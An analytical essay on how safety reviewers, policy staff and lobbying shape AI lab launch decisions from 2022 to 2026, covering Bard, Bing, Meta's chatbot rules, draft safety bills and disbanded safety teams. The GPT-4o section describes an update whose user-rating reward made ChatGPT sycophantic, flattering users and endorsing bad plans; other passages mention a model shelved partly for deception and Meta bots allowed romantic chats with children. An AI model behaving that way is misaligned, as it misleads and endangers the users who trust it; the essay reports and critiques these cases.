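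The reviewers probably had little influence on the decision to limit the launch. Google said it released Bard as an experiment because of the internal debates, but its leaders had chosen that label in December, before the reviewers reported. The reviewers' influence is clearer in a smaller change. According to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), the company's tests found that users might sometimes mistake Bard for a person, so it limited Bard's use of personal pronouns and references to itself as human. Responsible Innovation's work reportedly prompted that decision, which required little sacrifice from Google.

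Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, although ethicists and other employees had warned in writing the year before that the technology could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Five current and former employees told The New York Times that the company did not consistently enforce the guidelines from its Office of Responsible AI. Natasha Crampton, who ran the office, said that years of ethics work had let Microsoft "move nimbly and thoughtfully".

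Reviewers can be too cautious, so overruling them is not always a mistake. But the process should at least ensure that the decision-maker reads the original objection and records a reason for rejecting it. Gennai could have attached her corrections to the reviewers' evaluation instead of editing it. Sending the board a copy would make it even harder for a manager to soften the warning, and requiring sign-off would be a stronger safeguard.

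### A bad feeling against good numbers: GPT-4o in April 2025

Decision-makers can hear a reviewer's warning in full and still give more weight to quantitative results. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the mistake.

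During training, reward signals score a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers because people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI thinks this signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

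The leading candidate, called HH internally, did well in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gives a new version to some users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that people liked HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The Model Behavior team, a research group responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" and thought HH felt off.

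It is unclear how specific the objections were. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The specificity matters because engineers can test for sycophancy but can do little with a general sense that something is wrong.

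OpenAI considered whether to hold back an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and decided to launch it. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and users complained at once. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. It described the launch as "the wrong call".

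It was also understandable. The newsletter Interconnects points out that strange models are common in AI development, that it is hard to say what is wrong with them, and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. If testers had a bad feeling about ten out of 40 updates, and two of the ten would really do harm, a lab that blocked all ten would also lose eight good updates.

A better rule would require a specific test before launch whenever someone has a bad feeling about a model. An engineer could have given HH and the previous version a hundred foolish business plans and counted how often each praised them. That would have taken about a day and would probably have exposed the problem.

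OpenAI promised to formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an early trial phase for volunteers.

OpenAI replaced the withdrawn version with GG, a version from late March that Sam Altman's public comments also described as overly sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI had again accepted a known fault in the model's behaviour to keep its higher scores.

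### When policy staff agree: Meta's chatbot rules

Reuters' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* (2025) described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable behaviour for the company's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, so the company did not have to overrule its policy department.

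The document was long enough that the approvers may have overlooked the worst examples. But the rules forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, so whoever wrote them had thought about where to set the limit. Meta removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies," said the company should never have allowed such conversations, and admitted that it had enforced its rules inconsistently.

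Policy staff objected while Meta was preparing to release its AI companions in early 2024. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes their messages, which became public through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that creating romantic under-18 characters for adults was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that safety staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global policy, thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise and expected a public backlash.

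Meta's staff won one argument, at least in writing. According to a February 2024 message, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance and to block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, though he may already have held that view. The staff did not get the parental controls they wanted. One employee wrote that they had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, and that the leaders of the generative AI group refused, saying it was Zuckerberg's decision. According to the summary of a meeting that month, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed".

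Meta accused the attorney general of cherry-picking, and Stone said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg asking for limits. Zuckerberg wrote none of the cited messages, so they are evidence of what his employees understood him to want. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* found sexualised underage characters among Meta's chatbots, so the limit Zuckerberg reportedly supported had not held.

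Meta's management overruled some policy staff on parental controls, while others, in the legal and public policy departments, approved rules that the company later disowned. Giving those departments more power would not have prevented the rules from being approved. It would make more sense to give sign-off on rules about children to the child safety staff, who had shown that they would object.

Senator Markey, who had already urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, called the inclusion of such rules "inexplicable". Meta dropped the passages within weeks of a reporter asking about them, which suggests that nobody there wanted to defend them in public. If labs published their chatbot rules, they would have to answer outside readers' questions before a launch. Some details could help people evade the safeguards, but a lab could show those parts privately to outside specialists.

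### Whether a bad launch strengthens reviewers

An embarrassing launch could give reviewers more power, since executives have just seen the damage that ignoring them can do. The record after these five launches is mixed.

Google reported more than 500 reviews in 2023, over twice as many as in 2022, and said it reviewed every generative AI project. But in January 2024 Gennai left her post and Google split her team of about 30, moving roughly 90% of them into its trust and safety department. Google said this would strengthen their work by bringing them closer to product reviews. Reviews of its most advanced models went to Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council. That April, Pichai announced further moves in *Building for our AI future* (2024) and said Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features.

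Standard requirements could do more for safety than a small team that most product groups did not have to consult. They could also change what reviewers look for. The former employee quoted by Fox Business said that risk assessments came to focus less on harm to users and more on risk to Google's business.

After launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing, and after the 2025 update it promised to take testers' doubts more seriously. In August 2025 it told staff that the Model Behavior team, about 14 people, would join the larger group that refines models after their initial training, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*. The people who had objected to the 2025 update no longer had a separate team, though they may have gained more direct influence over training.

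The next default model, GPT-5, was less flattering, and outside psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems. By October the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year.

The best sign of a lasting change came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of deception. In 2025 the company had promised to treat deception, among other faults, as grounds for blocking a launch. That promise explains only part of the decision, because the Hugging Face break-in had happened shortly before. Any gain in power went mainly to technical safety staff.

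Meta announced parental controls in October 2025 and suspended teenagers' access to AI characters in January 2026 until the new version was ready, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* (2026). Staff had asked for those controls nearly two years earlier. By the time they arrived, Meta had faced damaging press reports, anger in Congress and a lawsuit close to trial. Any of these could explain the change, even if staff had gained no influence.

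xAI advertised new safety jobs after the Grok scandal. It also gained users. In the first 19 days of January 2026, average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher than in the same part of December, according to figures cited by Siddiqui and colleagues. An executive who cared mainly about usage could have concluded that ignoring the warnings had paid off.

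## Representing the company to governments

Labs employ public policy staff mainly to win better treatment from governments, and these staff rarely appear in accounts of disputed launches. Meta's are an exception because they approved the chatbot rules that the company later disowned.

A sceptic would say that most other policy work also serves to represent the company to governments. A published safety framework or a thoughtful paper on regulation reassures officials that the company can govern itself, even if the people who wrote it never change a launch. Career incentives also favour lobbying, because a chief executive is more likely to value getting a clause weakened than delaying a product.

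If the sceptic is right, we would expect labs to ask officials in private for weaker rules than they recommend in public, and the staff who deal with governments to pass few outside demands on to the company.

### Lobbying and campaign money

A lab's lobbyists meet legislators and their aides to explain how the technology works and argue for or against particular clauses. Their colleagues respond to official consultations, publish policy proposals and sometimes draft whole bills. Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their lobbying spending every quarter.

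Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 than in any previous quarter, $1.6 million and $1 million respectively, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). They set new records in the second quarter, with $1.97 million and $1.2 million (Quartz, 2026). Older companies still spend more. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, compared with $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes a *Financial Times* story. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any big technology firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Google, Microsoft and Meta lobby on many subjects besides AI, so their totals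 aren't directly comparable with those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. But Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it, and any company facing that many would hire lobbyists. The disclosures also leave out lobbying of state and European officials and what a lab spends on reviewing its launches, so they can't show whether lobbying is growing at the expense of launch review.

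Election spending is much larger than lobbying spending. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group backing candidates who favour AI safety rules, which is more than five times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) compared the gift with the $125 million that Leading the Future, a political committee, planned to spend on candidates who want lighter regulation. Leading the Future's backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

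Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations to such groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The total combines company money with personal gifts from executives and investors. Anthropic also has a conventional political action committee, which its employees fund with voluntary donations of up to $5,000 each a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

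A lab's public policy team may well have recommended a company donation, but it doesn't control how OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spends his own money. His donations could still affect OpenAI's policy staff. A manager who wants to prepare a launch for a law that hasn't passed yet may have to persuade Brockman, who has donated to help elect that law's opponents.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's $20 million is an exception, but it is small compared with what the other side planned to spend. The spending shows that labs want political influence, but the rules they have asked for show more clearly what they want it for.

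### What labs said and what they asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable AI models. In 2022, however, OpenAI had asked European officials not to automatically classify general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as "high-risk" under the EU's draft AI Act, according to documents that TIME magazine obtained. The draft put heavy duties on high-risk systems, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. OpenAI argued that the risk depended on what people used the models for. The version that the European Parliament passed in June 2023 gave general-purpose models separate, lighter duties.

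The two positions are compatible, since someone can sensibly want licences for a few future models and still think that GPT-3 doesn't belong in the same category as software that screens job applicants. OpenAI also said it had commented at the officials' request. Still, the rule it supported in public would have applied mostly to models that didn't exist yet, while the one it opposed in Brussels would have applied to products it was already selling. It is unclear how much OpenAI contributed to the lighter text, because Google and Microsoft wanted much the same thing.

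A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued developers that didn't comply. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should set the rules and that the bill might drive companies out of the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, replied that it asked large labs to do only what they had already promised.

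Wiener's reply matters for governance staff inside a lab because a chief executive can drop a voluntary promise the week before a launch. By opposing the bill, OpenAI kept the freedom to do so and denied its own governance staff a legal argument for keeping the promise.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the letter of opposition. He had previously been general counsel, and his account of the legal advice had led Mira Murati to send a model to the safety board. He therefore helped keep a review in place inside the company while arguing outside it against making safety duties compulsory. Both actions are consistent with a belief that OpenAI should be careful but should decide for itself what that requires.

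Anthropic took a middle course. It first asked for amendments to the bill, including one that would have punished companies for actual catastrophes instead of letting the state enforce safety measures in advance. That amendment would have done little to help staff arguing about a particular launch, since they could have cited only a lawsuit that might follow a disaster. After legislators changed the bill, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

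The next California bill, SB 53, relied more on published frameworks and less on prescribed measures. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, saying it would formalise practices that labs already followed.

OpenAI published its own federal proposal on 2 June 2026. This answered one complaint about its 2024 letter, that the company wanted Congress to act but had not said how. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the proposal came out the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, and alongside a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. A company that wants to shape a law has the most to gain at that stage, before legislators have settled on their own text.

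### The bill that Anthropic's chief executive had not read

The best comparison of a lab's public and private positions comes from Anthropic. In June 2026 the company published its Advanced AI Framework, which recommended that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators, disclose results and incidents, and answer to the government (Anthropic, 2026). The company also wanted governments to be able to block dangerous releases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, and asked Congress not to override state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one (Miami Herald, 2026).

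On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to order the block, and no other agency could suspend a model.

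Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

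These thresholds would have excluded much of what went wrong that summer. According to Politico's report, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), none of the hacking incidents labs had disclosed appeared to have caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Even after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, Commerce would have had to show that far worse harm was imminent.

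The draft did require outside evaluation. A lab could pay its evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. But evaluators would not need a licence, and Commerce could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

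Critics compared Anthropic's proposal with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim thought the proposal was much weaker on evaluators and on blocking a model, but better on security, on models that escape their developers' control, and on the risks of AI that automates AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the June framework written as a bill, and that the thresholds came from California law. He argued that the power to stop a model was substantial and therefore needed protection against abuse. He also agreed that the bar should not be so high that officials could never use the power, and promised to rewrite the clause on state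 laws.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first. He argued that with catastrophic risks, the government needs to be able to block a model at once and argue about it in court later. Hashim saw a company trying to protect itself from an administration that had already acted against it. Hashim's explanation fits the draft well, because Anthropic had recently lost the use of two models through a sudden government decision, and the draft would have made such a decision much harder. Even if the motive was self-protection rather than greed, the draft would also have weakened a safeguard against every other lab.

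Accounts differ on who approved the draft. In October a spokesperson told Politico that it represented the proposals in the June framework. In December, Amodei said that he had not read it and that the team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He has an obvious reason to distance himself from an unpopular document, but if his account is accurate, Anthropic's federal affairs staff could offer Congress a draft law in the company's name without the chief executive reading it. No product policy manager at a frontier lab is known to have similar freedom over a launch.

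By then Amodei had published stricter proposals of his own in an essay on 30 November. He wrote that the government should block the development of models that pass certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that he also wanted a federal agency or a government-licensed organisation to do the outside auditing. The confidential draft was therefore weaker than what the company recommended in public both before and after the leak, as the sceptic would predict. The difference came to light only because of a leak, so similar gaps at other labs could easily have gone unnoticed.

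### What researchers have found

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about industry's influence on American AI policy. They focused on regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests at the public's expense. The interviewees worried mostly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that pursued some goals and neglected others.

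Fifteen of the 17 described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned companies' influence over academic research, and nine mentioned their control of the information officials need. Seven thought officials deferred to companies because of the companies' status, and seven mentioned influence through the media.

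Several of these channels don't require anyone to mislead an official. A policy researcher at a lab may write an honest and useful paper on biological risks, and legislators may then spend a year on biological risks instead of job losses. Staff at small public agencies often know less about a new model than the people who built it, so they will rely on the company even if nobody pressures them. Wei and colleagues recommended building technical expertise in government, funding independent research and giving civil society groups better access to policymakers.

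The study collected experts' opinions about how influence works but didn't trace any law from a company's request to the final text. An official who accepts a lab's argument may have been captured by the industry or may have found the argument sound.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, instead searched news articles published around major international AI events for known methods of corporate influence. They identified 27 established patterns and found the techniques similar to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News stories are a skewed sample because journalists are more likely to write about a company that fights a rule than about one that quietly accepts it.

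Both studies support the claim that public policy teams work hard to shape regulation, but neither examined whether these teams also change what their employers release.

### How a promise to a government comes back

When a company makes a promise to a government, its own staff can cite that promise. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Meta, which didn't have one, published its first in February 2025, about a week before the next summit in Paris. Meta might have eventually written a framework without the promise, but the date suggests that the Paris summit at least affected when it was published. Public policy staff usually negotiate such promises, and in this case they created work that other departments had to finish.

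Safety frameworks began as internal policy at a few companies, and state legislators then took up the idea. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, in bills from California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, on requiring labs to publish and carry out these frameworks. Some states now require this by law.

Even when a lab supports a law it already obeys, the law can constrain its later releases. Anthropic said SB 53 would formalise existing practice, which implied that the law would require little change when it took effect. But a year later an executive under pressure may want to abandon the practice for a launch, and the law would prevent it. A lobbyist who helped to pass the law might change that launch more than anyone who worked on it directly.

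Promises help staff only if they are specific. A governance manager can use "we will publish our framework by the next summit," which has a deadline and an audience, but not "we take safety seriously."

### Government demands in 2026

In 2026 the US government intervened directly in how labs released their models, so we can check whether policy staff were the people it dealt with at the labs.

In the first dispute, over terms of use, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic insisted on keeping limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Those two uses were central to the standoff, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). In February, Amodei announced the refusal in a statement under his own name. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers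 that could endanger military systems, and the company went to court.

Amodei made the public decision, but product policy staff may have influenced it through rules they had already written. In 2024, Anthropic had published terms for government customers that relaxed some of its usage rules but kept the restrictions on weapons and domestic surveillance. When the Pentagon asked for more, it would have been embarrassing for the company to abandon that written position. Amodei holds strong views on both subjects and might have refused anyway, so at most the staff who wrote the rules made it harder for the company to give in.

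Outward and inward work conflicted directly in this dispute. Anthropic's government relations staff had good reasons to want a deal, since a hostile administration makes their job much harder. No public account describes what they advised, but if they argued for accepting the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic overruled them.

The refusal also led Senator Adam Schiff to begin writing legislation to limit AI in warfare and surveillance, so a restriction that started in one company's usage rules could end up binding its competitors.

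The second intervention came in June, within a week of Anthropic's general release of Claude Fable 5, when the administration imposed export controls that shut down two of the company's most advanced models. According to Politico, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, the decision came out of "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and Anthropic's executives. The government stopped a model that the company had already launched, which no policy team in the documented cases has done. The executives handled the calls, and nobody has described policy staff helping them prepare.

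Later the same month, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Stan describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request was motivated by cybersecurity concerns and came out of conversations with the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology policy office. Altman told employees on 24 June that the model would go first to a short list of trusted partners.

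OpenAI accepted a limited release mostly because the government asked for one. The company may already have been considering a staged launch, but there is no evidence of how restrictive it would have been. Someone at OpenAI also had to talk with the government, draw up a list of partners and turn the request into a launch plan. Public policy and product policy staff probably did this work, but Altman is the only person at the company whom the reports connect with the response.

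Even if the public policy team did lead the negotiations, it could have either sped up or delayed the release. Suppose officials had first asked a lab to wait 60 days before giving the model to anyone, and the team persuaded them to accept a 30-day preview for 20 partners instead. The team would have had a large influence on the release by getting the model to customers sooner than the government wanted.

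### The argument from profit

Some critics think it is pointless to look for influence case by case because profit will decide in the end. Training a frontier model costs so much that only large technology companies and major investors can pay for it, and they expect a return. On this view, a lab that keeps turning down profitable launches will lose its funding, computing capacity and researchers to a less careful competitor, so its internal rules will last only while they do little harm to profits. Their favourite example is November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, and he was back as chief executive within days.

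These incentives can affect even policy staff who aren't cynical. Executives can reject a proposal they dislike or cut the budget of the team that wrote it, and employees with salaries and shares at stake soon learn which proposals not to write. The critics make an exception for technical safety research, because a more reliable model is also a better product. Their doubts are about work that would let outsiders constrain the company.

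This explanation fits OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and Anthropic's draft bill, and the stronger record of technical safety staff in the best-documented cases of restraint. It also helps explain why policy staff elsewhere mostly win changes that require little sacrifice from the company.

The argument goes too far if it means that internal governance never matters. Anthropic gave up Pentagon business and sued the US government over two restrictions on use. In November 2026 it announced a delay of at least six weeks before the main training of its next frontier model, and OpenAI said it had taken a similar step. A defender of the argument could reply that such sacrifices help the companies later by attracting safety-minded researchers or impressing regulators, and they may. But if every sacrifice is counted as a strategic investment, no decision could be evidence against the argument.

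Labs under similar pressure also behave differently. All of them need enormous amounts of money and compete for the same customers, but xAI had two or three people on its safety team for most of 2025, while its rivals had dozens. Investors leave executives some room to choose, and staff can influence those choices. The examples of sacrifice are nevertheless stronger evidence of executives' influence than of policy staff's, because Amodei and Altman announced them and no policy team has a documented part in the decisions.

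The critics also underrate how much governments can change what is profitable. Once a law or a credible threat makes a careless launch expensive, executives have a commercial reason to listen to the person who understands the law, so profit pressure increases the influence of policy staff. But that influence depends on outsiders, and a lab that lobbies successfully for weak rules will also weaken its own reviewers.

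A policy team's work with governments and its work on release decisions inside the lab help each other when the lab makes specific commitments that officials can check. They compete when the lab mainly wants freedom of action, or when one executive is responsible for both, as at Google when it launched Bard. Competition looks more common in the evidence from 2022 to 2026. Labs have mostly supported duties they already met and resisted those that would have let someone else stop a launch.

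Separate reporting lines would help a little, as they do between medical and sales staff at drug companies. A register of promises might help more. Public policy staff would record every commitment they made to an official and send it to the people who run release review. If a lobbyist had told a Senate office in March that outsiders test each flagship model for two weeks, a governance manager could cite that entry in June when someone proposed allowing only five days. Lobbyists would probably promise less once they knew that colleagues would hold the company to its commitments, but officials could rely more on the promises they received.

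## Resignations, dismissals and disbanded teams

Staff who keep losing arguments inside a lab can resign, and many people have left AI companies since 2020, willingly or not. These departures, which critics often cite as proof that safety and policy staff have no power, are weaker evidence than they look, partly because many of the people who left were technical researchers who had never worked on a policy team.

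### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. When people leave, the organisation suffers, but its managers don't learn what went wrong. They can learn that from complaints, though they can also ignore them.

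Complaints are harder to ignore when the person complaining might leave. Suppose a researcher asks a lab to delay a launch by three weeks, and executives think there is a 50% chance that she will quit if they refuse. Losing her would set back another project by ten weeks. The expected setback from refusing is five weeks, so even executives who care only about speed should agree to the delay. Now suppose a policy manager makes the same request, and losing him would set the lab back two weeks. Executives who care only about speed should refuse, even if they are certain he will quit.

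A policy manager's threat to resign can influence a lab for other reasons. A head of policy who resigned publicly might embarrass the company in front of legislators or take colleagues along. But most policy staff are not well known, and a lab can usually launch a model without them.

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Their threat succeeded in restoring him as chief executive, even though the board had formal authority over him and its directors no longer trusted him. Employees' ability to leave therefore does not always favour caution.

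A threat to leave loses its force once someone carries it out. People who have resigned no longer see test results or attend launch meetings, and they may not hear about the next model until the public does. Hirschman also thought Nigeria's railways stayed bad partly because the customers who would have complained most had switched to lorries. Similarly, if the most worried people at a lab resign, the next risky launch will face fewer objections.

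Staff who stay and object can also lose influence. Hirschman discussed officials in the Johnson administration who doubted the Vietnam War but kept their jobs. Their colleagues came to expect their dissent, which made it easy to discount and let the administration feel that it had heard both sides. A policy manager who objects to every launch could be discounted in the same way.

A resignation can show that someone lost an argument they cared about or that their job had changed, but not how often they had won before. A manager who wins nine disputes out of ten might resign over the tenth, while another who loses all ten might stay for the salary. Anyone judging influence by counting resignations would wrongly conclude that the first manager had less.

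### Google, Microsoft and OpenAI's exit agreements

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI research team. In late 2020, Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for complying and said she would plan her departure if Google did not meet them. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she says the company fired her. In either case, her managers preferred losing her to meeting the conditions. Mitchell then searched her own work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company.

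Their dispute was about a publication, so it is weak evidence of how much policy teams influence launches. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team is more relevant because it helped product teams apply the company's AI principles to their designs. The team had about 30 people in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. An executive told the team then that Microsoft's chief executive and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft laid off the remaining members in March 2023, a month after it launched its Bing chatbot.

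Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI. Scott helped lead the council that oversees that office, so he was both a sponsor of responsible AI and a source of the pressure for speed.

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign that spring, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists reported the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them. OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's earned equity and released most former employees from the ban on criticising it.

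The agreements make the earlier record harder to interpret, because someone who left OpenAI quietly in 2022 may have been either content or protecting their savings.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. It asked labs to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators. California's SB 53 later met part of this request by requiring large developers to set up anonymous internal channels. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the group called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. Without them, outsiders could not check whether any particular release had been reckless, though the signatories could fairly reply that confidentiality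 agreements were what they were protesting against.

### OpenAI's disbanded teams

| Team | Main work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Technical research on controlling AI systems smarter than people | Dissolved in May 2024, with its work moved to other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Policy research, and advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AI that matches human abilities | Dissolved in October 2024, with its staff dispersed |
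| Mission Alignment | Explaining the company's mission to employees and the public | Broken up in February 2026, with its staff reassigned |
| Preparedness | Technical tests for catastrophic risks, and safeguards against them | Disbanded in July 2026 according to the *Financial Times*, which OpenAI denies |

Only AGI Readiness was clearly a policy team. Superalignment, which had about 20 people in late 2023, was a technical safety team led by two machine-learning researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. Fortune reported in May 2024 that Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" and accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products".

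Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had "a lot more to do". He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then wrote in a longer post, reproduced in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, that there was "no proven playbook" for developing such powerful AI and that safety research would continue.

Leike's departure may have helped prompt OpenAI to create the board's Safety and Security Committee, which it announced eleven days after he explained why he left. OpenAI gave the committee 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards, and the committee has outlasted the team Leike left. But OpenAI was also facing bad press about its exit agreements at the time, and it initially gave Altman a seat on the committee. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, where he could do similar research but could no longer argue with OpenAI's executives.

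OpenAI started its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam, a researcher. When it disbanded the team, it made Achiam "chief futurist" and described the change as routine. Reviewing launches was never the team's job, so its disbanding is poor evidence about who influences launches.

Preparedness matters more, because its tests feed directly into release decisions. Two successive heads of the team left the post in less than a year. Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist, moved to other research in July 2024. A former senior employee quoted in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* said Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in 2025 and became an intern at the company because he wanted to write code again.

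Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026. Saachi Jain replaced him, at first temporarily. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that OpenAI put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. This was the second time in under two years that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

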